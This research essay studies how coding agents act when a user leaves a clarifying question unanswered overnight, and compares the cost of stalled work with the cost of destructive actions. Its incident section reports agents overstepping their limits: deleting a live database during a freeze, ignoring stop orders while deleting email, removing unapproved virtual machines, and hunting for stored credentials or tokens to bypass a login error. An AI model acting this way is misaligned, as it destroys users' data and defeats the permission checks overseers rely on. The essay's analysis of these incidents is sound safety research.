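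Models may not have needed to ask about some of the gaps. In one problem, a program adds cards to a stack of 100 or removes them, and Fang and colleagues deleted a sentence guaranteeing that the stack never runs out. But the remaining text allows at most 100 moves, so a careful reader could infer the guarantee. A model that doesn't ask about such a gap is being sensible, but the scoring counts it as a miss.

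Li, Wu and Chang (2026) got much better results from models of the same generation in *ClarEval*. They had GPT-4o rewrite 750 programming problems in three ways, by removing the goal, removing constraints, or replacing exact terms with vague ones, such as "organize" for "sort". They tested eleven agents on the 2,250 rewritten problems. In conversations of up to five turns, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered 82% of the missing details and GPT5-Coder recovered 95%.

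Two differences between the tests probably explain the difference in results. Li and colleagues told every agent to ask about unclear instructions and not to guess, and the missing information in their problems was harder to overlook. One rewritten problem amounts to "I have a list of integers, write a function to process them", which nobody can start on without asking what to do. When GPT-4o had to write code without asking, it solved only 9% of the rewritten problems, compared with 89% once the missing information was filled in. The old column is more like a missing tie-break rule, because the agent can produce a plausible result without noticing that anything is missing.

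Li and colleagues conclude that strong coding models often lack the skill to communicate well. Their results support this only weakly, since GPT5-Coder, their example of a strong coder, led on most measures of asking questions. They don't report a coding score for each agent that would allow a direct comparison. Their text also gives GPT5-Coder a lead of eight or nine percentage points in spotting the main question, but their table shows a lead of about one.

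Two of the paper's findings matter more for unattended work. The harness seems to make a large difference. GPT-5 recovered 75% of the missing details when it ran in Codex but only 40% in Aider, another coding tool. Agents also differ in how they group their questions. GPT5-Coder tended to ask several at once and obtained each detail after 1.5 turns on average, while Qwen2.5-Coder waited for each answer before asking the next question and took 2.4 turns. The extra turns are a small annoyance when the user is at the desk, but each one can add a day's delay when the user checks in only once a day.

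All of these models are now old. GPT-6 Astra was in none of these studies, and newer models may notice more.

### What happens after nobody answers

Users often leave an agent's messages unanswered. In *Having Lunch Now* (2025), a study of an agent that helped people plan their days, 109 of 336 conversations ended with the agent's last message unanswered. But tests of how agents ask for missing information almost always supply a reply. In *AppWorld-UL* (2026), where agents must get a choice or a confirmation before they can finish, the user answers and may change the instructions. Ambig-SWE, which has agents repair software from incomplete bug reports, also includes a simulated user who has the missing details.

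The simulated user replies even when it has no information to offer. In ClarEval, it tells the agent to follow standard best practices, and in AgentHabit, it hands the decision back to the agent. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) adds an inattentive user who sometimes gives replies like "Just go with your best guess." These replies are more like a user choosing to skip a question than a user not responding at all.

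A few studies come closer:

- *HoosierHelp* (2026), a test of agents that find social services, includes impatient users. One asked for housing help in Brazil, Indiana, and told the agent to hurry up. GPT-4.1-mini searched with a county and an appointment time that the user had never mentioned, and recommended the wrong service.
- *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026) compares negotiating agents that have a live user to consult with agents that have none. It is about whether a user is available, which the agent knows from the start, and not about a question that gets no reply.
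- M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, trained a small model to ask about the picture a user wanted. Some of their simulated users ran out of patience at a point the model couldn't predict, and it then had to describe the picture from what it had learned so far.

The picture study comes closest to the case of an unanswered question. In 456 sessions with 76 people, the trained model helped users match a reference picture more closely with fewer questions. But once the user stops answering, the model has to finish the picture and can't wait, work on something else or leave part of it undecided. A wrong picture is also easy to discard. The training reward treats a lucky guess the same as an answer from the user and gives no credit for disclosing an assumption.

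No published test seems to measure what a coding agent does after it asks a question and gets no answer. The arguments over waiting, guessing and continuing to work therefore rest on how people expect agents to behave.

### A test with four outcomes

Such a test would not be hard to build. It should use jobs like the database restructuring, each with one missing detail that the project's files don't supply, some work that doesn't depend on that detail, and one step that the agent can't undo. The researchers would choose the right answer at random from two plausible ones. An agent that guesses should then be right about half the time, and a much higher rate would mean that the files contained clues to the answer.

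The agent would need a question tool that lets it continue while the question is open. With a blocking question, there would be no behaviour to observe when nobody replies. As soon as the agent asked, the researchers would save the session and the database and continue from four identical copies:

| Outcome | What the model receives | What would count as a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | The user's decision to keep the column | Leaving the column out |
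| Deliberate skip | A notice that the user saw the question and chose not to answer | Deleting the live column |
| Timeout | A notice that ten minutes have passed and the user has not decided | Deleting the column, or reporting that the user left the choice to the agent |
| No reply | Nothing further | Deleting the column, or reporting the job as finished without mentioning the open question |

Because the copies share the same history, any consistent difference between them must come from the reply. The researchers should also record whether the agent finished the independent work, since an agent that stops would otherwise get a perfect safety score. Giving the agent the answer at the end would show whether it can find and correct any work it based on a wrong guess.

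About 200 sessions would be enough to distinguish an agent that deletes the column 10% of the time from one that deletes it 20% of the time. If a model asks in only 40% of its runs, the researchers would have to start about 500 runs to get 200 in which it asks. They should also report the other 300, because those show what the agent does when it doesn't ask.

It would be most useful to compare how agents respond to a timeout and to a deliberate skip. If agents are more cautious after a timeout than after a skip, harness developers can rely partly on accurate messages. If agents treat the two alike, the harness has to block the step that depends on the user's answer.

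## How much an answer is worth and when it must arrive

An agent that goes ahead without an answer may guess the missing detail correctly, or the detail may not matter. Waiting makes sense only if the answer would improve the result enough to justify the delay. Several groups have measured that improvement by giving agents the same incomplete tasks with and without answers, and one also varied when the answer arrived.

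### Repairing software from a vague report

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025; presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026) starts from 500 reports of problems in open-source Python programs. The reports come from SWE-bench Verified, a standard test in which a model must change a program's code until a set of tests passes. Human reviewers had already confirmed that each report contains enough information to solve the problem.

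The researchers had GPT-4o replace each report with a short summary, and told it to omit enough detail that a coding agent could not solve the problem from the summary alone. The summaries keep the general complaint but lose most of the error messages and code samples. People who write incomplete reports usually include more technical detail than this, so the experiment probably overstates how much detail an ordinary request lacks.

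Each model worked under three conditions:

- **Full:** it had the original report and some of the developers' discussion, with nobody to ask.
- **Hidden:** it had only the summary, with nobody to ask.
- **Interaction:** it had the summary and could question a simulated user up to three times.

GPT-4o also simulated the user, with access to the original report, the discussion and the names of the files that needed changing. If these didn't contain the answer, it replied that it didn't have the information. The prompt required the models to ask questions because they seldom did otherwise. The results therefore measure how much answers help an agent that asks.

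The success rates below are rough, because I worked them out from a breakdown in the paper. The paper's text gives lower rates, between 41% and 46%, for the two newest models.

| Model | Year | Questions per problem | Solved after asking | Score as a share of the Full score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2025 | 4.0 | 62% | 89% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 2025 | 6.0 | 55% | not given |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 2024 | 3.8 | 40% | up to 80% |
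| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 2024 | 3.5 | 28% | up to 80% |
| Deepseek-v2 | 2024 | 4.6 | 7% | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2024 | 2.6 | 5% | 54% |

Every model did significantly better with answers than without, by as much as 74%, but still did significantly worse than with the full report.

The last column gives each model's score after asking as a percentage of its score with full reports, although the paper at one point describes it as the share of the gap that the models recovered. Suppose a model solves 50 problems with full reports, 30 with summaries and 40 after asking. It reaches 80% of its full score, but asking recovered only half of the 20-problem gap between summaries and full reports.

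Answers didn't reduce the agents' work. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 75 steps when it could ask and 65 when it couldn't.

Some answers were also worth much less than others. Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 60% of the problems where it had obtained the names of the files to change, and 38% of the rest. For Claude Sonnet 4, the figures were 67% and 61%. The models chose when to ask for file names, so the two groups of problems may differ, but a stronger model probably gains less from being told something it could find in the code. Both Sonnet models tended to explore the code first and ask only about what they couldn't find there. The database agent should do the same, and ask only about things like what the billing department reads.

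### What answers are worth to newer models

All of these models are at least a year old, and coding agents have improved a lot since then. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) lists Claude Opus 5 at 97% on the original reports in September. A model may also have memorized the published fix for a well-known problem. Vijayvargiya and colleagues suspected something like this when Qwen 3 Coder correctly filled in a missing rule about two-digit years. Memorization can't supply details internal to one company, such as what its billing department reads.

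More recent work suggests that users' answers haven't become less valuable as agents have improved at coding. In *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 100 tasks from jobs on the freelancing website Upwork. Each client had paid at least $4,000 for new software. The agent received an incomplete request, could question a simulated client without limit, and then wrote the software without further help. It passed only if the software met every requirement in the tests.

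| Model | No client to ask | Questions before coding | Complete requirements from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

GPT-6 Astra, the best of the nine models tested, passed 67% of the jobs after asking questions. Pass rates without answers are low partly because each job had about five requirements, and one wrong guess was enough to fail it. Even without a client, GPT-5.6 Luna met 37.5% of the individual requirements.

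*HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026), a study for the data company Scale AI, found a similar gap. Agents with full information solved 80–90% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts. When they had to decide for themselves whether to ask, the best reached about 30%. Instructions that pressed them to ask raised Codex from 7% to 53%, but Claude Code only from 3% to 15%.

These tests select for tasks where the missing information matters, but agents can often succeed without it. *LHAW* (2026) removes information from long tasks and sorts the incomplete tasks by how agents perform on them. In one set of 100, the missing detail caused failure in 31 tasks and led to varying results in 34. The agent succeeded anyway in the other 35, so waiting overnight for an answer would not have helped.

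### A separate agent that looks for gaps

An agent may not notice while writing code that it lacks information. *Ask or Assume?* (Edwards and Schuster, 2026) divided the work between two agents, one that edits the code and one that reads the record of the work and looks for missing information. In tests with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on an underspecified version of SWE-bench Verified, the pair solved 69.4% of the problems, compared with 61.2% for a single agent that had to check for gaps itself.

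*When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), a blog post about the research, adds that agents with nobody to ask solved 54.8%. It also gives enough detail to work out where the improvement came from, assuming the usual 500 problems:

| Problems | Number | Solved with nobody to ask | Solved by the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pair asked questions | 344 | 153 (44%) | 227 (66%) |
| The pair didn't ask | 156 | 121 (78%) | 120 (77%) |

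The pair therefore chose well when to ask. It asked about three questions per problem where answers helped, and lost almost nothing by asking none on the rest. An overnight agent needs this selectivity because each unnecessary question could leave it waiting all night.

Edwards and Schuster's method may not work as well in other settings. *CONTRA* (2026), which proposes a rival method, reports that theirs often misses necessary questions in short programming problems.

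It is also unclear how close the pair came to the best possible result. The blog post gives 70.4% as the score with complete reports, but ScienceToStartup's *Ask or Assume?* (2026), an automated summary of the paper, gives it as the score of an agent that knew the report was incomplete and had to ask before starting. If the summary is right, an agent that is made to ask first does as well as one with a second agent looking for gaps.

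The timing of the questions would matter for unattended runs. According to the blog post, the pair asked 42% of its questions early in the work and 43% in the middle, while the agent that was forced to ask questions asked 98% of them early. A user who starts a job at 10 pm and goes to bed at 11 could answer the early questions but would sleep through most of the others.

### Estimating the cost of an absent user

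The simulated users in these experiments always reply, so nobody has directly measured the effect of an unanswered question. The best available estimate is the difference in pass rate between an agent that gets answers and one that has nobody to ask. For GPT-5.6 Luna on the Upwork jobs, that difference is 43 percentage points. If a night's work is worth $200 when the software passes and nothing when it fails, the answers are worth $86 on average, well above the $25 cost of the 15-minute planning interview.

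The estimate could be too high or too low. An agent that has asked a question knows which point is open and can take the cautious option there and mention it in its report, while an agent that never asked may not realise that anything is missing. The comparison may therefore overstate the harm done when a user doesn't reply.

Real users are also less reliable than simulated ones. The simulated clients on the Upwork jobs were given the complete requirements, and a second model checked each reply before the agent saw it. About 300 of their 4,418 draft replies were still wrong. A real user answering from memory at 11 pm, with nobody checking, may well do worse, and an agent has less reason to wait for a less accurate answer.

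### How quickly an answer loses its value

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, controlled when the answer arrived. They ran 84 incomplete tasks from *LHAW* with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and some also with DeepSeek V3.2. The tasks came from three tests: MCP-Atlas, where agents use online tools; TheAgentCompany, a simulated office; and SWE-Bench Pro, where agents repair code.

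The researchers first counted how many actions each model needed with complete instructions. In later runs, they sent the missing detail after the agent had taken 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of that many actions, in a message such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." The agents couldn't ask questions. In two other conditions, the agent had the detail from the start or never received it.

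The researchers distinguished four kinds of missing information. In the database job, they might look like this:

- **Goal:** whether the user wants a finished restructuring or only a proposal.
- **Input:** which of two copies of the customer data is current.
- **Constraint:** whether the new layout must keep the old column.
- **Context:** what the company means by an "active" customer.

They expected goals to lose value fastest, because nearly everything an agent does depends on the goal. Let *C*(*t*) be the share of the agent's actions up to time *t* that depend on the missing detail, and *V*(*t*) the value of receiving it then. They proposed that

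*V*(*t*) ≤ *V*(0) × (1 − *C*(*t*)).

If 10 of an agent's first 40 actions depend on the detail, the answer keeps at most three-quarters of its original value. This assumes the agent can't undo those actions, which is true of a sent email but not of an edit on a branch.

The table gives the percentage of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded. A case is one task attempted by one model.

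| Test and missing information | From the start | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online tools: goal | 80 | 78 | 50 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 40 |
| Online tools: input | 57 | 46 | 36 | 36 | 32 | 25 | 33 |
| Code repair: goal | 83 | 86 | 81 | 67 | 81 | 71 | 46 |
| Code repair: input | 83 | 100 | 92 | 79 | 79 | 75 | 63 |
| Code repair: constraint | 81 | 81 | 74 | 74 | 74 | 68 | 56 |

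When models used online tools, learning the goal early improved performance by 38 percentage points. Learning it 30% of the way through improved performance by only 10 points, and learning it at 70% didn't help. In one task, the user wanted a CSV file, but the models produced JSON by default. Models told this 10% of the way through wrote CSV, but those told at 90% had already finished a JSON file.

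Answers about input were worth less at first but lost value more slowly. An agent that doesn't know which table holds the customer records can often find it by looking through the database.

On code repair, late answers kept much of their value. An answer about the goal was worth 40 points when it arrived 10% of the way through the task and 25 points at 90%. An answer about a constraint, the kind most like the question about the old column, kept about half its value. A coding agent can usually edit its own files again, which may explain the difference.

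Gulati and colleagues state more generally that an answer after the halfway point is worse than no answer, but their figures barely support this. The clearest case is tasks with online tools, where 25% of agents succeeded when the answer arrived 90% of the way through, compared with 33% when it never arrived, a difference of about two cases out of 28. On code repair, late answers led to better results than no answer in every row of the table.

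Some code repairs needed only one action, so all five messages arrived at the same time, including those counted as late. Each row of the code-repair results rests on only 18 to 31 cases, and some late answers led to better results than earlier ones, probably by chance. In the simulated office, even agents with complete instructions succeeded so rarely that timing could make little difference. Counting the best of three attempts also overstates how well an overnight job would do, since it usually gets only one.

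Late answers also waste work. On code repair, when the answer arrived 10% of the way through a run, the agent took an average of 0.7 actions that an agent with full instructions would not have taken. When the answer arrived 90% of the way through, the average was 10.4. These figures are an upper limit on the waste, because some of those actions were useful exploration.

### Which answers can wait until morning

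At 11:20 pm, the database agent might have any of several questions open. A reply at 7:20 am would help with some much more than others:

| Open question | What the agent did overnight | What the reply can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Singular or plural table names? | Chose plural | Everything; renaming takes minutes |
| Must the old column stay? | Left it out of the new layout on a copy | Everything; the agent adds a line and reruns the script |
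| Which of two layouts? | Built everything on one of them | The final result, but not the lost night |
| Must the old column stay? | Deleted it from the live database, with no backup | Nothing, unless another copy exists |

The question about the column appears twice because its value depends on what the agent does after asking. An agent that works on a copy can use the answer at any time, but if it has already deleted the column from the live database, the answer comes too late to prevent the loss.

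The question about the layout is harder to handle because no single step destroys anything. The answer loses value gradually as the agent adds code that relies on its guess.

### Questions to ask before the user leaves

If the database job behaved like the online-tool tasks and took eight hours from 11:20 pm, an answer about the goal would lose about three-quarters of its value by 1:45 am. A user who goes to bed at 11 would in practice have to answer before then. The agent should therefore ask about the goal first, then about constraints that affect the whole layout. It can ask about input last, since it has a fair chance of finding those answers itself.

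In Li and colleagues' tests on Upwork jobs, agents passed much more often when they had to finish their questions before coding. GPT-5.6 Luna's pass rate was 49% under that rule and 26% when it could mix questions with coding. For GLM-5.3 Flash, the rates were 39% and 13%. The researchers suspect that agents that mixed the two confused old assumptions with new answers. Another possibility is that these agents put off important questions, because they could ask later, until they had written the wrong code.

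However, an agent can't ask everything at the start. *HiL Bench*, the test behind Scale AI's figures, uses gaps that an agent discovers only as it works. In the real Upwork conversations, 69% of the requirements missing from the initial request came up in the first quarter of the exchange, and the rest came up later. Agents also stop asking too soon. When they stopped, they typically had full details of only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements, depending on the model.

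A good compromise is for the agent to explore the project for perhaps 20 minutes, then hold the planning interview, and use written defaults to settle later questions.

### How long to wait for each answer

The earlier rule for time limits compares the loss from waiting with *L*, the expected loss from guessing. If the agent can still repair the result after a late answer, *L* is only the loss from making the repair multiplied by the chance of needing it.

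Suppose again that there is an 80% chance that the user is at the desk and would reply in two minutes on average, and that a user who has left returns after eight hours on average. If the agent has a 50% chance of choosing the wrong table names, and renaming them would take ten minutes, *L* is 5 minutes and the agent should wait about 3.6 minutes. If it has a 25% chance of choosing the wrong layout and losing eight hours, *L* is 120 minutes and it should wait about 11.5 minutes, counting the small chance that an absent user returns early.

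These limits differ by only about 7.9 minutes, although one mistake does 48 times as much harm as the other. After ten minutes of silence, the user has almost certainly gone, so waiting a few more minutes is unlikely to bring a reply. If *L* is above 480 minutes, as it easily could be for a deletion from the live database, the agent should not guess at all.

For the layout, the order of the work matters more than the length of the wait. If the agent has five hours of work that doesn't depend on the layout, it can do that first and start on a layout at 4:20 am. A wrong guess then wastes three hours of work instead of eight by the time the user returns, and *L* falls from 120 minutes to 45.

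The agent should also keep the question open after it guesses. If the user was reading the documentation and replies at 11:45 pm, the agent has lost a few minutes of work on the wrong layout, as long as the harness still delivers the answer.

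## What stalled work and unsanctioned action have cost

In the database example, the costs of $200 for the idle night and $4,000 for the deletion are invented. Real losses of both kinds happen, but deletions are better documented. Users often post screenshots when an agent deletes a database, and researchers catalogue the case, while hardly anyone records that an agent spent the night waiting for a reply.

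### Some well-documented cases

In July 2025, an agent on Replit, a website for building software, deleted a live database. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which lists 487 events involving AI agents, records that a freeze on changes was in force and that the agent had repeatedly been told to change nothing. The user, Jason Lemkin, later reported restoring the data with a rollback.

Summer Yue's OpenClaw agent deleted email in February 2026 after losing an instruction to wait, and it ignored orders to stop. Willison reproduces a screenshot of the exchange. Yue had asked the agent only to suggest what to archive or delete. Yue was following on a phone when the deletions began, and sent four messages between 6:00 and 6:03 pm. The last three told the agent to stop, but it carried on, and Yue had to run to the computer to end the program.

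OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails. It had planned to move old messages to the trash, so Yue may have been able to restore some. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* adds that Yue had become overconfident because the same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox.

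AI companies have also published cases from their own staff. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a user who authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three named virtual machines (simulated computers running on a server). The model couldn't find those machines where it looked, so it chose three others without asking. It killed the programs running on them and forcibly removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that uncommitted work on one machine may have been lost, and it stopped when the user objected.

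In another of OpenAI's cases, a user had asked the model to keep a remote job running, but the job couldn't read its files. The model searched hidden folders for saved login credentials, copied them to the remote machine and restarted the job. Anthropic's internal log includes a similar case, in which an agent hit a login error and looked for other access tokens instead of asking for permission.

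In July 2026, three developers reported losing data to GPT-5.6 Sol (Ticong, 2026, *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*). Joey Kudish said that the model finished its task correctly, then began a cleanup nobody had requested and passed a wrong path to a subagent, which deleted files from Kudish's home folder. Matt Shumer reported losing almost all the files on a Mac. Bruno Lemos posted a screenshot of the model's output stating that it had run destructive tests that cleared the tables of a live database.

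Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI, quoted by Willison (2026), said the company had investigated a handful of reports of deleted files. Most commonly, the user had given the model full access to the computer, with no sandbox and no automated reviewer. The model tried to change the home folder setting to point to a temporary folder, then deleted the real home folder by mistake. This probably explains Shumer's loss, since Shumer was using full-access mode, but it doesn't explain the cleared database.

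| Case | Was the user absent? | Did the agent ask? | What did it ignore? | What was lost? | Recovered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit database | Unclear | No | A freeze on changes | A live database | Yes, according to the user |
| Yue's inbox | No, on the phone | No | An order to wait, then three to stop | Hundreds of emails | Unclear |
| OpenAI's virtual machines | No, at least by the end | No | The limits of the approval | Possibly uncommitted work | Unclear |
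| OpenAI's credentials | Unclear | No | The limits of the request | Nothing reported | – |
| Anthropic's access tokens | Unclear | No | A login error | Nothing reported | – |
| Kudish's files | Unclear | None reported | No order reported | Files in the home folder | Yes, from backups |
| Shumer's files | Unclear | None reported | No order reported | Almost all files on a Mac | Unclear |
| Lemos's database | Unclear | None reported | No order reported | Tables in a live database | Unclear |

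### What cases without a question can show

None of these agents is known to have been waiting for an answer when it overstepped. A longer time limit on questions would therefore not have saved any of the data, and the cases are weak evidence about how long an agent should wait. When the model deleted the wrong folder or ran the wrong tests, it apparently had no doubts to raise with the user. Backups and restricted access protect against such mistakes whether or not anyone is present.

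The cases with the virtual machines and the credentials are more useful. In both, the agent lacked something it needed and found a substitute when it should have asked. An agent that does this while its user is available will probably do it overnight too. OpenAI found that this behaviour can be stronger when the prompt stresses persistence, and developers are especially likely to write such prompts for unattended runs.

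Yue's case is the closest to one in which a user leaves an agent's question unanswered. Yue had effectively told the agent to treat silence as a no, but it acted without a reply.

Judging by these cases, a wrong action can destroy as much as a whole home folder or a company's live data.

### How much damage the catalogues record

In *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (2026), data loss was the most common harm among 72 incidents in real use, with 32 cases, followed by disclosure of data and escapes from a restricted environment, with ten each. The paper attributes 27 incidents to unchecked authority, meaning that a person doing the same job would have faced a confirmation step, a limit or narrower permissions. In another 27 the agent went beyond its task, and in 25 it acted on the wrong target.

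A confirmation prompt might well have prevented some of the 27 incidents involving unchecked authority. But on unattended runs, it would also have delayed harmless commands until morning.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) studied 207 incidents and exploits in which agents damaged or leaked files. Where the reports showed whether the user could recover, 40% of the losses were at least partly permanent. The agent carried on as if nothing was wrong in 68% of the cases where its reaction was described. Most users noticed immediately, but 10% of those whose reaction was known found out only later.

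Those last two figures matter most for overnight work. A user at the desk can stop an agent soon after it deletes the wrong folder, and may still find the files in a recent backup. If the agent deletes the folder at 11:30 pm and doesn't notice the mistake, it can work from the damaged version all night, and an automatic backup may copy that version over the good one.

None of this shows how likely a particular run is to go wrong. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) confirmed 547 safety failures among 16,586 problem reports on GitHub, about 3%, but nobody knows how many runs succeeded for each problem reported. OpenAI simulated its own staff's coding work and found that GPT-5.6 Sol took seriously unwanted actions more often than GPT-5.5. OpenAI describes the absolute rates as low.

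Anthropic sampled nearly a million tool calls by its business customers' agents and found that 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent that takes 2,000 actions in a night would take roughly 16 irreversible ones. Most of them would be what the user wanted, and a coding agent working on a branch may take fewer, but a long-running agent would still have several chances in one night to make a permanent mistake.

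### How often agents pause, and for how long

Agents ask users fairly few questions. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real sessions from open-source developers, found that Claude Code stopped for clarification in about 3% of turns, or about one question for someone who sends 30 requests in a day. Users interrupted it in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns. Anthropic had found instead that Claude asked more often than users interrupted. The two studies cover different users, which may explain some of the difference.

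Users who approve actions by hand see permission prompts much more often. Trębacz and colleagues counted actions in OpenAI's internal use and found that about one in 14 would have needed approval.

*From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) examined 35,037 coding sessions in ordinary use and found that the model and its tools were running for 20% of the median session. Pauses took up the rest. Most lasted between one and ten minutes, and some lasted overnight.

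*TraceLab* (2026) attributes 92.3% of session time to the person and the rest to the model and its tools. Counting at most one hour of each gap lowers the person's share to 64.3%. These figures imply that about three-quarters of all session time came after the first hour of a gap, so long absences account for much more of the waiting than time people spend thinking at their desks.

Neither study separates unanswered questions from other pauses. A session also sits idle when the agent has finished and the user has nothing more to ask or has left the window open. So the figures are an upper limit on stalled work, and the real amount could be far smaller.

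OpenAI probably has the data to measure how much work stalls. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, calculated how long Codex ran for each user per day. They removed every gap of more than 30 minutes, because most such gaps are periods when Codex is waiting for the user. This suits a study of how much work agents do, but it excludes an eight-hour wait for an answer about a database column and counts a 25-minute wait in the middle of a turn as running time. If OpenAI published the total length of the gaps it removed, and how many of them began with a question, that would give a much better estimate of stalled work than anything now available.

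### One person with several agents

A stalled agent matters less to a user who has others still working. Johnston and colleagues found that about a third of Codex users outside OpenAI ran at least two agents at once at some point during a week in June 2026. Inside OpenAI, 89% did, and nearly 29% ran five or more. For an OpenAI employee at the 99th percentile, agents did about 71 hours of work per day, equivalent to three running around the clock. Much of that work was presumably unattended, since nobody can watch agents 24 hours a day.

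Most of the 14 developers in *ParallelPilot* (2026) ran two to four sessions at once, answering questions in one while another ran a build or a test. This kept them occupied all day, which may also make stalls harder to notice. A developer busy with three other agents may not see one agent's 40-minute wait as lost time.

Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code act without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while the most experienced users did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They apparently let the agent work and step in when something looks wrong. This is reasonable during the day but gives no protection while the user is asleep. Yue's experience suggests that even a user who is awake and holding a phone may not be able to stop an agent in time.

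### Why few people report a lost night

Stalled runs leave little trace. A user who finds a question from the agent in the morning will usually answer it and move on. The software worked as intended, so there is no bug to report, and some users will blame themselves for going to bed. Small wrong assumptions leave just as little trace, because the user either corrects them the next morning or never learns of them.

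No public catalogue seems to count stalls, though they sometimes show up indirectly, as in the complaints that led to Claude Code's 60-second limit. The catalogues of harmful actions are not random samples. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (2026), a study of 30 episodes in which users lost control of a coding agent, deliberately favoured well-documented incidents. It warns that such reports can't show how common the problem is or what happened in cases nobody reported. Most of its reports also end once the user finds a workaround, so they reveal little about longer-term consequences.

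Deletions go unreported as well. The deletion of the wrong virtual machines is public only because OpenAI chose to include it in its system card, and a company that loses customer data to an agent may prefer not to disclose it. Counts of recorded cases can also overstate the damage. Anthropic's set of 52 real cases in which Claude overstepped includes some actions that did no damage because an employee refused them.

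Invented figures can illustrate the effect of this bias. Suppose that users report one deletion in ten but only one lost night in 10,000. A public record of 100 deletions and ten lost nights would then represent 1,000 deletions and 100,000 lost nights. At $200 each, the lost nights would cost $20 million. The deletions would cost more in total only if they averaged over $20,000 each.

A single serious deletion does more harm than a single night of stalled work. Nobody has measured how often either happens, so we don't know which does more harm in total.

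### Frequent small losses and rare large ones

The numbers in this example are made up. A user runs an agent on 250 nights a year. On 100 of those nights, the agent has a question, on average halfway through the work, and the user doesn't answer until morning, so each wait wastes $100.

If the agent guesses instead, one guess in five is wrong and costs $150 to fix. One guess in 400 also leads to a destructive action that costs $20,000. A more careful agent recognises that ten of the 100 questions involve a step that can't be undone. It waits for answers to those ten and guesses the rest, which cuts the number of destructive actions by 90%.

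| Policy | Waiting | Wrong guesses | Destructive actions | Total per year | Total if a destructive action costs $100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always wait | $10,000 | $0 | $0 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Always guess | $0 | $3,000 | $5,000 | $8,000 | $28,000 |
| Wait only before permanent steps | $1,000 | $2,700 | $500 | $4,200 | $6,200 |

Few users would experience these averages. In a given year, 78% of users whose agents always guess would see no destructive action. They would each save $7,000 compared with waiting and might conclude that guessing is safe. The other 22% would lose at least $20,000 each and end the year at least $13,000 worse off than if their agents had waited. Most users would therefore find that guessing saved them money, even if each destructive action cost $100,000 and guessing cost nearly three times as much as waiting on average.

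Larger organisations can plan for these losses more easily. A company with 100 such users would expect about 25 destructive actions a year if its agents always guessed, so it would soon learn how much they cost and could budget for them. A freelancer might go four years before an agent destroys a client's database.

The careful agent does best in both columns because it gets most of the small savings while avoiding most of the large risk. Assuming it recognises nine out of ten dangerous steps in advance, it would remain cheaper than an agent that always waits unless a destructive action cost more than about $250,000. If it recognised only half of them, with everything else unchanged, that limit would fall to about $50,000.

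The table also leaves out actions like those that affected Kudish, Shumer and Lemos, where the agent isn't known to have asked anything. Losses from such actions would add to every row, including the first, because an agent that always waits for answers can still delete the wrong folder between questions.
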